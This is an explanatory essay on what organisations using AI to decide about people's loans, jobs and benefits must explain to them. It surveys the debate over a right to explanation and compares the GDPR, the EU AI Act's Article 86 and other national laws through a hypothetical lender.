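# What AI systems that decide about people should be required to explain

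## Explaining a system and explaining a decision

Banks, employers, landlords, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people. The software takes in facts about a person, such as income or work history, and produces a prediction, such as the chance that the person will repay a loan. The organisation then acts on the prediction. A *consequential decision*, such as refusing someone a loan, a job or a benefit, is one with legal or similarly serious effects on the person it concerns, the *affected person*. Lawmakers in several places now require organisations to explain these decisions, but there is much less agreement on what the explanation has to contain.

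A person whose bank has refused them a loan can ask how the bank's system works and why the bank refused them. A *system explanation* describes how the system works overall, for any applicant. A *decision explanation* describes why the system produced a particular result for one person. A bank could give either explanation in full without giving the other.

### A hypothetical lender

Suppose a lender asks every applicant for three facts: income, existing debt, and the number of months spent at the current address. It also has records of its past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A programmer fits a formula to those records, adjusting its numbers until the chances of default it gives for the old loans match what happened as closely as possible. The formula is the *model* and the old loans are the *training data*. For each new applicant, the model gives a *score*, which here is an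 estimated chance of default. The lender refuses anyone whose score is 10% or more. Somebody at the lender chose this cut-off, the *threshold*, rather than fitting it to the data, presumably by weighing the losses on bad loans against the income from good ones.

The *developer* builds the system, and the *deployer* uses it to decide about people. A lender that builds its own model is both, but one that buys a model from a software company is only the deployer and may know little about how the company made it.

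Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi gave an influential account of the difference between the two explanations in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), where they separated "system functionality" from "specific decisions". The paper came out of a dispute over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. System functionality covers a system's general logic, purpose and envisaged consequences, and their examples include decision trees, criteria and requirements specifications. An explanation of a specific decision covers the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result, such as the weight each fact carried in that person's case. They added that only the system can be explained before a decision, since there is no result yet, while both can be explained afterwards. The lender could announce on its website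 that it uses income, debt and time at address to estimate the chance of default, and that it refuses applicants with a high estimate. But it has to wait until someone has applied before it can tell her that her score was 11% and that her debt did most to raise it.

The point about timing is weaker for simple models. Wachter and colleagues concede that if an organisation fully discloses a simple or linear model, people can in principle predict the rationale of a decision in advance. With a three-input model, the lender could publish its formula and let applicants work out their own scores before applying. Even with a complicated model, an organisation could let people submit made-up cases to see in advance what result a given set of facts would bring.

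Other names for the same division are in circulation. Computer scientists usually speak of global and local explanations, as Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) do in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, and some legal scholars speak of model-centric and subject-centric ones. The legal scholars' list of what a model-centric explanation can include is a useful inventory:

- the setup: what the modelling was meant to achieve, what family of model the developer chose, and which settings the developer fixed before training;
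- a description of the training data, with summary statistics, their origin, and what exactly the model predicts (for the lender, whether "default" means one missed payment or a loan written off, which changes every score);
- performance figures on cases that the model did not meet in training, with separate figures for important groups;
- a simplified picture of the overall logic, for instance a ranking of the inputs by importance;
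- the process by which the developer trained and tested the model and screened it for undesirable properties.

The simplified picture is necessarily incomplete, because if it reproduced the model's results exactly, the lender could use it instead of the model. A subject-centric explanation starts from one person's facts. It can show which changes to those facts would have altered the result, which past borrowers most resemble her, what sort of people got the same treatment, or how reliable the model is for people like her.

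### What explanations are for

Lazar (2022) describes explaining as giving a particular audience a justified understanding of something, where what counts as justified depends on the audience's goals. Feeling that one understands is not enough. Someone who wants to copy a Lego model needs a causal account of how to put it together, and a different goal would call for a different account. So what an explanation of the lender's system should contain depends on who will read it and what they plan to do next.

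A person who wants to contest a lender's decision needs to know which facts the lender used, how they counted, what rule the lender applied, and whom to write to. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) holds that a useful explanation should answer at least one of these questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. A refused applicant who has only her own file cannot answer the last question. Sometimes the people affected do not even know that an algorithm was used. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022, now archived) describes a lawyer whose older, disabled client had lost home care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The lawyer could not work out why until a witness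 mentioned in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility.

Correcting data requires much less explanation. If the lender has typed an income of 52,000 as 25,000, the applicant needs to see the figure and have a way to change it, but she doesn't need an explanation of the model. The stakes can still be high. *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls* (Matthews, 2020) cites figures for E-Verify, a non-AI system used in the US to check whether employees may legally work. Between 2006 and 2016, its errors caused legal workers to lose roughly 130,000 jobs and delayed their start in 580,000 more. Many of the errors occurred because employers gave people no chance to challenge or correct the information.

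Someone who wants to plan her conduct needs a different explanation, and may need it long before she applies. She wants to know what the lender rewards and which of those things she can change. She can pay down debt, but she can only wait for the months at her address to add up. If she puts off a move for that reason, she may raise her chances of getting a loan without becoming more likely to repay it. A list of inputs is therefore poor guidance for planning unless it comes with an explanation of which inputs affect repayment and which are only correlated with it.

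Public oversight requires information about many people. A regulator or journalist who asks whether the lender treats newcomers to a city unfairly will learn almost nothing from one applicant's refusal letter, even an honest one. They will learn a good deal from the training data, the error rates for different groups and the reasons for counting time at address. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes the concerns of a system's builders, who ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, from those of a person subject to it, who asks whether the treatment is fair and what to do differently next time. The White House also cited a benefits system whose criteria had changed without anyone outside noticing. People lost benefits because of data entry errors and other flaws, which were discovered only after someone demanded and received an explanation of the system.

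A document written for one of these readers can be useless to another. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car. Engineers investigating a crash need a detailed record of everything that affected the car's behaviour, whereas the driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist ahead.

Explanations also take time and money, so nobody proposes them for every decision. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, society tends to demand one when the decision affects somebody other than the person who made it, when knowing whether it was wrong has some value, and when there is some reason to suspect an error. They do not treat these conditions as a strict test, and a serious injury can make up for weak suspicion. Requiring suspicion is still a problem for a refused borrower, who may have no way of telling that her refusal looks odd until she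 knows something about how the system works. They partly address this by saying that society may want explanations publicly and in advance where decision-makers have the power and the incentive to profit at others' expense, as company directors do.

### Whether there is a right to an explanation

A purpose shows why an explanation would be good to have, but not that people have a right to one. Vredenburgh tries to establish that right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), using the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that rights limit what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. On this view, a proposed limit is a right only if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

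She has in mind an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to those who make the rules, to use the rules to guide one's own conduct, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. She argues that this interest becomes weighty in institutions that are both hierarchical, with some people holding authority and knowledge that others lack, and realistically unavoidable, because they can coerce people or because they provide goods people need. She thinks such an institution is neither legitimate nor fair if the people under it cannot learn its rules or correct its errors. Opaque bureaucracies threaten this interest as much as opaque algorithms do. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate schoolteachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find no one to tell them why.

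Vredenburgh must next show that explanation is necessary, and that something less demanding, such as evidence of wrongdoing, would not be enough. The test case is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on the personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and with only this information, and no explanation from anyone, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer. A person who learns that her credit score cost her a job will not usually know what the employer took the score to indicate, or that it is doubtful evidence of trustworthiness. To contest its use, she needs the employer's reasons for relying on it.

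The remaining issue is cost. An explanation simple enough to follow may be too crude to act on, but one tailored to each person may cost the decision-maker too much. She responds by defining the right mostly as a right to an explanation of the system. She argues that decision-makers owe people a high-level description of the rules, the main reasons for them, and an account of what people in general can do to get the outcome the rules favour. They do not usually owe a detailed history of the individual decision. Free experts and advocates, modelled on welfare caseworkers, would help with the rest. In support, she cites an Australian scheme that sent out welfare debt notices on the assumption that people earn their yearly income evenly over the year. Many notices were wrong because many claimants had seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could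 correct mistakes without learning how their own notice had been produced.

On this account, the hypothetical lender would have to give its applicants the 10% threshold, its reasons for counting time at address, and some general information about what makes borrowers more likely to repay. Vredenburgh adds that an explanation is of little use without a procedure for appeal. When a high-stakes process distributes harms or entitlements, the right rules out methods so opaque that people cannot learn how to conform to the rules. More abstract explanations may be enough when such a process distributes benefits.

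Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), accepts most of the reasons for wanting explanations but doubts that they establish a right to them. Suppose a mortgage lender tells an applicant that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. That may be enough to help her plan, but anyone judging the decision's fairness also needs to know whether loan history counts because it indicates responsible borrowing or because it correlates with wealth. Taylor draws three difficulties from cases like this. With complex models, it may be impossible to identify reliably what made the difference. An automated system may be unable to have reasons in the sense that people do. And a serious right to explanation would require far more openness from banks, hospitals and police forces than anyone ever asked of bank managers and actuaries. She proposes judging automated decisions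 by their outcomes instead, so that a system's consistently favouring the rich would be enough reason to act. She admits that it is unclear how well this would protect fairness and individual autonomy.

Other critics focus on the scope of the right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases "too rare and scattered" to support something as weighty as a right. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) challenge the appeal to self-advocacy directly. They argue that an explanation that serves self-advocacy must reflect what actually drove the decision and be open to independent checking. When decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, both requirements conflict with accuracy, so a general duty to explain in depth would make decisions worse. They would keep the duty where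 legality, fairness or trust calls for it.

These objections are stronger against decision explanations than against system explanations. The lender's formula has no reasons for counting months at an address, but the person who chose to put that question on the form presumably did. Taylor accepts that a system can have reasons by proxy in this way, and that one could reasonably ask for them if the company became more open. The remaining obstacle is secrecy, which a law can limit. Judging the lender by its outcomes would still require system-level information, because somebody has to know whom it refused and how often its predictions failed. But aggregate outcomes will not help the applicant whose income the lender mistyped. The trade-off between explainability and accuracy is harder to answer. It may be mild in lending, because the lender has decided in advance to predict default, but a model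 with two hundred inputs might well predict default better than one with three and be much harder to explain.

### How system-level items entered policy

In 2017 the US and European policy councils of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, issued seven principles, which Matthews sets out: awareness of possible biases, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. The principle on explanation covers both the procedures an algorithm follows and the specific decisions it makes. Much of the rest concerns the system. Builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data and explore the biases that the collection may have introduced. Institutions should record models, algorithms, data and decisions so that auditors who suspect harm can examine them. They should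 also document how they tested their models, including routine tests for discrimination, and what the results were. The councils also held institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms produced them.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues took the opposite approach the same year. They acknowledge that an AI system can be explained by laying out its rules, as one explains how to bake a cake, but they reserve the word "explanation" for the reasons behind a particular outcome. Still, their survey of US law includes a duty much closer to explaining a system. A government agency must publicly explain a new policy, but courts usually presume that its later decisions under that policy are correct unless there is evidence against them. A scoring model that a lender applies to every applicant is more like the policy than like any single decision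 made under it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a finer classification for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions. Its *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation. *Rationale* covers the reasons for a decision, and *responsibility* covers who developed and runs the system and whom to ask for a human review. *Data* covers what information went into the decision and the model. *Fairness* covers the steps the organisation took to avoid bias, *safety and performance* covers those taken to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust, and *impact* covers those taken to monitor its effects on individuals and society.

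Each type has a process part, about how the organisation designed and ran the system, and an outcome part, about the individual result. For the data explanation, the process part includes where the training data came from, who chose the sources, and how the developer checked the data's quality, tried to make it representative and divided it between training and testing. The outcome part is the facts used about the individual person. The split is uneven in places, and the ICO describes the responsibility explanation as, strictly speaking, all process. The ICO does not expect organisations to give every recipient all six types, and it asks organisations to adjust the detail for staff, affected people and auditors.

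Four items recur in these lists under various names: the training data, the algorithm, the failures recorded during building and testing, and the predictions significant enough to affect people. The training data matter to a borrower who has recently arrived in the country and wonders whether the lender's past customers included anyone like her, and to an auditor who suspects that the old loan records reflect the prejudices of the staff who made them. People who want to plan, or to object to the use of a factor, need a description of the algorithm, meaning the procedure that leads from an applicant's facts to a score and from the score to a decision. Recorded failures show how often the model was wrong in testing and for whom. They can give a refused applicant grounds for suspicion that she would otherwise lack, and they help the lender's staff judge when to distrust a score. An applicant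 can hardly dispute a predicted 11% chance of default if she has received only a refusal letter, and a regulator cannot check such predictions against what borrowers later did without knowing what the model was predicting and which scores led to a refusal.

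## When the duty arises and who owes it

An applicant who is refused a loan can ask the lender about the system's training data, algorithm, recorded failures and predictions, but the lender has to answer only if her case meets a law's conditions. These concern the kind of decision, how much of it was automated, whether it used her personal data, whether it went against her, and whether she has to request an explanation.

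Suppose the lender stops refusing people automatically. A clerk now sees each score alongside the applicant's file, and she may lend to someone whose estimated chance of default is above 10% or refuse someone below it, but she follows the score 98 times out of 100. Some laws entitle the applicant to an explanation whatever the clerk did, while others do so only if her part was a formality.

### Which decisions count

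Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers any decision that has legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affects her, rather than a fixed list of decisions. The preamble gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example. The UK kept this test when it rewrote its version of the GDPR. An open test can cover uses that no legislator foresaw, but people have to argue about borderline cases, such as an unusually high price.

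The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a list to the open test. Its Article 86 lets people obtain an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and must rest on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in the act's Annex III. The current list, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes systems for recruitment, school admissions, public benefits, creditworthiness, policing, asylum and the courts. It covers pricing systems for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, and credit scoring but not software for detecting financial fraud. An applicant denied a loan because of a fraud detector may therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even though she lost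 the same loan as someone denied because of a credit score.

The AI Act also applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Software that applies a programmer's fixed rule, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed a year's income, would probably not meet that definition, but it would still carry out automated processing under the GDPR.

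Other laws are narrower or apply to only one sector. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive covers creditworthiness assessments, generally for loans of up to €100,000 but not for mortgages. California's rules on automated decisions cover lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, but not insurance, which Colorado's new act covers. South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to "high-impact" AI in listed fields, including hiring and loan screening. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds only the federal government, so it covers a refused benefit but not a refused bank loan. Australia instead uses an open test, which covers decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

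### How much the machine has to do

Whether a clerk takes part in the decision matters most under the GDPR, because Article 22 applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Articles 13 to 15 require meaningful information about the logic involved and the significance and envisaged consequences for the person, "at least" where Article 22 applies. The words "at least" leave room for a wider duty, but the regulation names no other case in which this information is compulsory.

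A lender cannot avoid Article 22 merely by involving an employee in the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, explain that the employee needs both the training and the authority to depart from the machine's proposal. On a widely held view, though, Article 22 ceased to apply once the procedure ensured that a person examined each case, even if that person tended to defer to the machine (automation bias).

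The clerk's 98% agreement rate does not show which side of this line she is on. She might read every file with care and find that the model is usually right, or she might be clicking through a queue. Telling the difference requires knowing what information she sees, how long she spends on it, and what happens when she disagrees. A Dutch court considered similar evidence after Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) recounts that, for three of the drivers, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The burden of proof was on Uber, which helped the drivers because Uber held the records.

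The Court of Justice of the European Union widened Article 22 in the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency, had supplied a loan applicant's score to a bank, which then refused the loan. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but withheld the rest, arguing among other things that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. The Court reasoned that otherwise the bank would usually lack the information the applicant wanted, and the agency that had it would not have to provide it.

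If our clerk gets her scores from an agency, the applicant has a good claim against the agency, however conscientious the clerk is. The German judges who referred the case to the Court said that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The position is less clear if the lender built the model itself, because the judgment concerned a score sent to a third party. Such a lender could still argue that its clerk makes a genuine decision. But it would be strange for the applicant to have weaker rights because the people who calculate the score and the clerk who uses it share an employer.

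The UK has kept the word "solely" and defined it. Under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. UK courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court decided it after the UK had left the EU's legal order.

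California's rules require a similar inquiry. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To keep a decision outside the rules, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Whether the rules cover a lender can therefore depend on how carefully its clerk reviews the output. Many loan applications are exempt anyway, because California's privacy statute excludes personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law.

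The remaining laws cover the clerk's decisions even if she is careful. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever an assessment of creditworthiness "involves" the automated processing of personal data. Colorado's act covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision. Australia's law applies if a computer program does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision, and Canada's directive includes systems that only support an official's judgement. South Korea's act defines high-impact AI by its field of use and its possible effect on life, safety or basic rights, and does not mention who makes the final decision.

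Article 86 of the AI Act belongs with these, although its exact reach is uncertain. It applies only to decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of" the system's output, and the preamble narrows this to decisions based mainly on that output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue for a broad reading that includes any use capable, by its nature, of substantially influencing the result. They reason that *SCHUFA* had already removed much of the need for a separate right, and that we should not assume the legislature passed a provision that added nothing. This is an argument from purpose, and a court could give the word "mainly" more weight. Our clerk's decisions would be covered on either reading, because she follows the score 98 times in 100 and so bases her decisions mainly on it.

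Annex III systems can also fall outside the high-risk category if they do not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that when a developer validly uses this exemption, the right to an explanation is lost too, but that a deployer of a high-risk system cannot avoid explaining by claiming the system played only a minor role. The exemption does not cover credit scoring, because an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

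I find the case for the lower threshold fairly strong.

If the duty to explain applies only to decisions made "solely" by an automated system, a lender can avoid it by adding a human reviewer. A token review costs little and is hard for an outsider to expose. It would not remove the duty if the test were whether the system influenced the decision. But that test would also cover a lot of ordinary software, including tools that only sort files for a person who then reads them properly.

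### Personal data, bad results and having to ask

Most of these laws apply only if the system used personal data. Article 86 does not have this condition, but the difference seldom matters, because a system can hardly score a person without using some fact about her. It matters more whether a law covers only decisions that went against the person. The GDPR's duties and Article 18(8) apply to approvals as well as refusals, so a borrower who got her loan can still ask how the lender assessed her. Colorado requires the fuller explanation only for adverse results. Under Article 86, the person must herself consider that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

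Someone who does not know that a system was involved is unlikely to ask for an explanation, as with the Medicaid client whose lawyer learned of the algorithm only in court. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR deal with this by requiring organisations to give the information unprompted, when they collect the data or soon after they get it from someone else. Article 15 lets the person ask at any time, and the Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025) that she can obtain an explanation of the particular decision. The UK's Article 22C also requires organisations to provide information about the decisions without waiting for a request.

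Article 86 and Article 18(8) both require an explanation only when the person asks for one. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, proposes that deployers explain significant decisions without being asked. It also proposes that a deployer who thinks it owes no explanation give its reasons within a short, fixed time. Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and without that notice few people would know to use Article 86.

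### Who owes the explanation

The duty usually falls on the organisation that uses the system. This makes sense because a loan applicant, for example, knows her lender but may never have heard of the company that built the model. The lender may not know enough to answer, however, so some laws also require developers to inform the organisations that use their systems. *SCHUFA* is an exception because it places the duty on the agency that calculated the score. South Korea's act is another because it binds "AI business operators", which include both companies that develop AI and those that offer products or services using it.

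| Law | Trigger | Who owes it | Recipient | Date | The clerk's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, using personal data | Controller, including a credit agency whose score the lender draws strongly on | The person, unprompted and on request | May 2018 | Covered if her review is a formality or an agency's score drives it |
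| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessment involving automated processing of personal data | Creditor | The consumer, on request | 20 November 2026 | Covered |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on an Annex III system, which the person considers harmful | Deployer | The affected person, on request | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 December 2027 | Covered in principle, but gives way to other EU rights |
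| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement, using personal data | Controller | The person, unprompted | 5 February 2026 | Covered if her review is a formality |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision; fuller duty after an adverse result | Deployer | The affected person | 1 January 2027 | Covered |
| California's rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Business subject to the state's privacy act | The consumer, before use and on request | 1 January 2027 | Covered only if her review is a formality; much bank data exempt |
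| Australia's Privacy Act | Program makes, or contributes substantially and directly to, a significant decision using personal information | Organisation or agency subject to the act | The public, through the privacy policy | 10 December 2026 | Covered, by a general description only |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI in a listed field | AI business operator | People affected by the system | 22 January 2026 | Probably covered |
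| Canada's directive | Federal department automates all or part of an administrative decision | The department | The person dealing with the department | April 2019, for systems from April 2020 | Not covered: private lender |

Australia's duty differs in kind from the others. An organisation must state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or help make. This system explanation is addressed to everybody and gives little detail. An applicant can read it before applying, but if she is refused, she learns nothing from it about her own case.

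### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce them. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

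The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III but keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of Article 113's exceptions mentions it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 almost certainly has no practical effect yet. It gives rights against deployers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in the deferred Section 1 of Chapter III. The Commission drew this conclusion while the amendment was still a proposal, in slides for national officials circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It explained that provisions such as Article 86 might already apply, but without practical effect, because nobody is subject to them until Article 6 applies. The final law dropped the flexible starting date discussed in those slides but deferred the same sections, so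 the reasoning still holds.

An applicant could try to argue the opposite, since Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" without citing Article 6, and the list already exists. But by its own terms, the annex lists the high-risk systems "referred to in Article 6(2)", and the act's definitions give no other meaning for "high-risk". The Commission's slides do not bind a court, but its reading is the more natural one.

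Many people will have to wait beyond December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private lenders and employers have no final deadline. (The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives the pre-amendment cut-off of 2 August 2026.) The preamble to the amending law extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model. An employer could therefore start using a recruitment system in 2029 and owe no explanation under Article 86, if the developer first sold that model before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since.

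How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders, for example, routinely refit their models to newer loans. The original act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". This is roughly a change that the developer did not plan for in the system's initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The test is awkward to apply to older systems, the ones it is meant for, because most of them have no such assessment to compare against.

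Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC reads this as excluding cases covered by the GDPR's right to an explanation, and according to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical impact for that reason. It probably adds little for consumer loans, since the Consumer Credit Directive covers the clerk's decisions and has applied since 20 November 2026. The delay therefore harms borrowers less than it harms job applicants and benefit claimants. If a recruiter genuinely reviews each score before rejecting applicants, Article 22 of the GDPR may not help those applicants, but Article 86 would have.

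### Colorado's narrower act

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in consequential decisions. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, carry out regular impact assessments, and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general. People harmed by a decision were to receive the reasons for it, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal.

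None of this took effect. The governor signed the bill with stated reservations, technology companies objected to its cost, and the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. The legislature then replaced the act with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new act drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It keeps the requirements for notice that the technology is in use, an explanation after an adverse result, and ways to seek correction and human review.

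A refused borrower may notice little difference, since most of the parts addressed to her survived. The requirements that were lost mostly concerned the system as a whole. Under the 2024 act, an impact assessment had to describe the categories of data the system used, the measures of its performance and its known limitations, and the attorney general could demand to see it. A regulator would need records much like these to judge whether the lender treats newcomers unfairly.

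### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The law that postponed the AI Act's duties was half of a package the Commission proposed in November 2025. The other half, usually called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and is still under negotiation. Two of its changes concern explanations.

The Commission's first proposed change would let organisations refuse a request for access under Article 15, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. At present her purpose does not matter. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a patient could obtain his medical records even if he wanted them for a claim against his dentist. Under the proposal, a lender might try to turn away an applicant who wanted evidence for a discrimination claim.

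The second change is to Article 22, which currently allows an organisation to take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract. Turki notes that an equally effective human alternative can count against that necessity. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could have made the decision would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. This would make more automated decisions lawful, but it would not in itself remove the duty to explain them. The restriction on access requests threatens explanations more directly.

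The Commission presents the package as simplification and estimates that it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. More than 100 civil society organisations have called it a covert attempt to dismantle digital protections. The most concrete objection comes from Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who analysed the proposal for the European Trade Union Institute. They examined how four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or successful claims would have gone under the amended rules. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the platform matched, priced and rated them, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. The researchers concluded that Uber would have had broader grounds to resist. They identified arguments that companies would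 gain, but not whether courts would accept them, and the institute has a side in the dispute. However, the Commission carried out no full impact assessment to compare with their analysis.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as streamlining the rules on data, privacy and cyber reporting. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, a report for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, summarised it more critically as protecting trade secrets, weakening data protection and releasing personal data for AI training. Members of the European Parliament have tabled many changes, and the privacy group noyb analysed over 1,000 of them for its *Ranking* (2026). Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November. In its briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German security consultancy usd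 expects agreement in the first half of 2027. Until then, Articles 15 and 22 apply as they stand.

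## How much must be disclosed when the method is secret

Article 15 of the GDPR does not specify how much information about the logic of an automated decision counts as "meaningful", or what a company may withhold because its method is a trade secret. The leading authority on both questions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

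### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, identified in court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her anything more.

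The company that scored CK told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit was very good, so it could hardly describe the assessment that had led the operator to refuse her a €10 contract.

In October 2019 a federal court held that the agency had infringed Article 15, because it had neither given CK meaningful information nor adequately explained why it could not. The judgment became final, but the agency provided nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough. She then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

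Under Austrian law, an enforcement order has to leave no doubt about what the losing party must do, since a daily penalty can run until it complies. The Vienna court therefore could not just repeat the words "meaningful information". It had to list what the agency owed CK, and it appointed a university professor to help. As Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) explained when it referred the case to the CJEU, the expert thought CK needed at least:

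- the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced her score;
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals matter because many scoring systems work in steps. Suppose the hypothetical lender gave 20 points for one to three years at an address and 35 points for anything longer. An applicant who had lived at her address for 34 months would learn from the intervals, but not from her own value of 20 points, that she was two months short of the next step.

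With these four items CK could recalculate her score, but she still could not be sure that the agency had used the formula it gave her. Anyone can devise a formula afterwards that produces the right number for one person. The expert therefore wanted a list of the scores, for at least 100 people, that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The agency would have to document all of these cases, or at least 25 chosen by the court, in the same way as hers. It would also have to justify any score that did not fit the formula. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the agency's computer systems.

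The list is demanding, but the comparison cases are a sensible test because it is much harder to invent a formula that fits a hundred people than one that fits only CK. However, these cases are other people's credit records, which creates a new problem.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether Article 15 guaranteed seven items of information even where a trade secret was involved. It also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check whether the agency's account was true. The court thought she must, because otherwise a company could make up an explanation and she could not object.

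### What the CJEU required

The CJEU held that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to obtain a particular result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court reached this reading partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Some translations of "meaningful" stress that the information should be useful and others that it should be important, and the Court treated these senses as complementary. It relied more heavily on the purpose of the explanation, which is to let people contest automated decisions under Article 22. They cannot properly do so without understanding the reasons for the decision.

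The Court also settled whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had denied in 2017. It found "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers both how the mechanism functioned and the result it produced. A company covered by Article 15 must therefore give a decision explanation and a partial system explanation, limited to how the system bears on the person asking.

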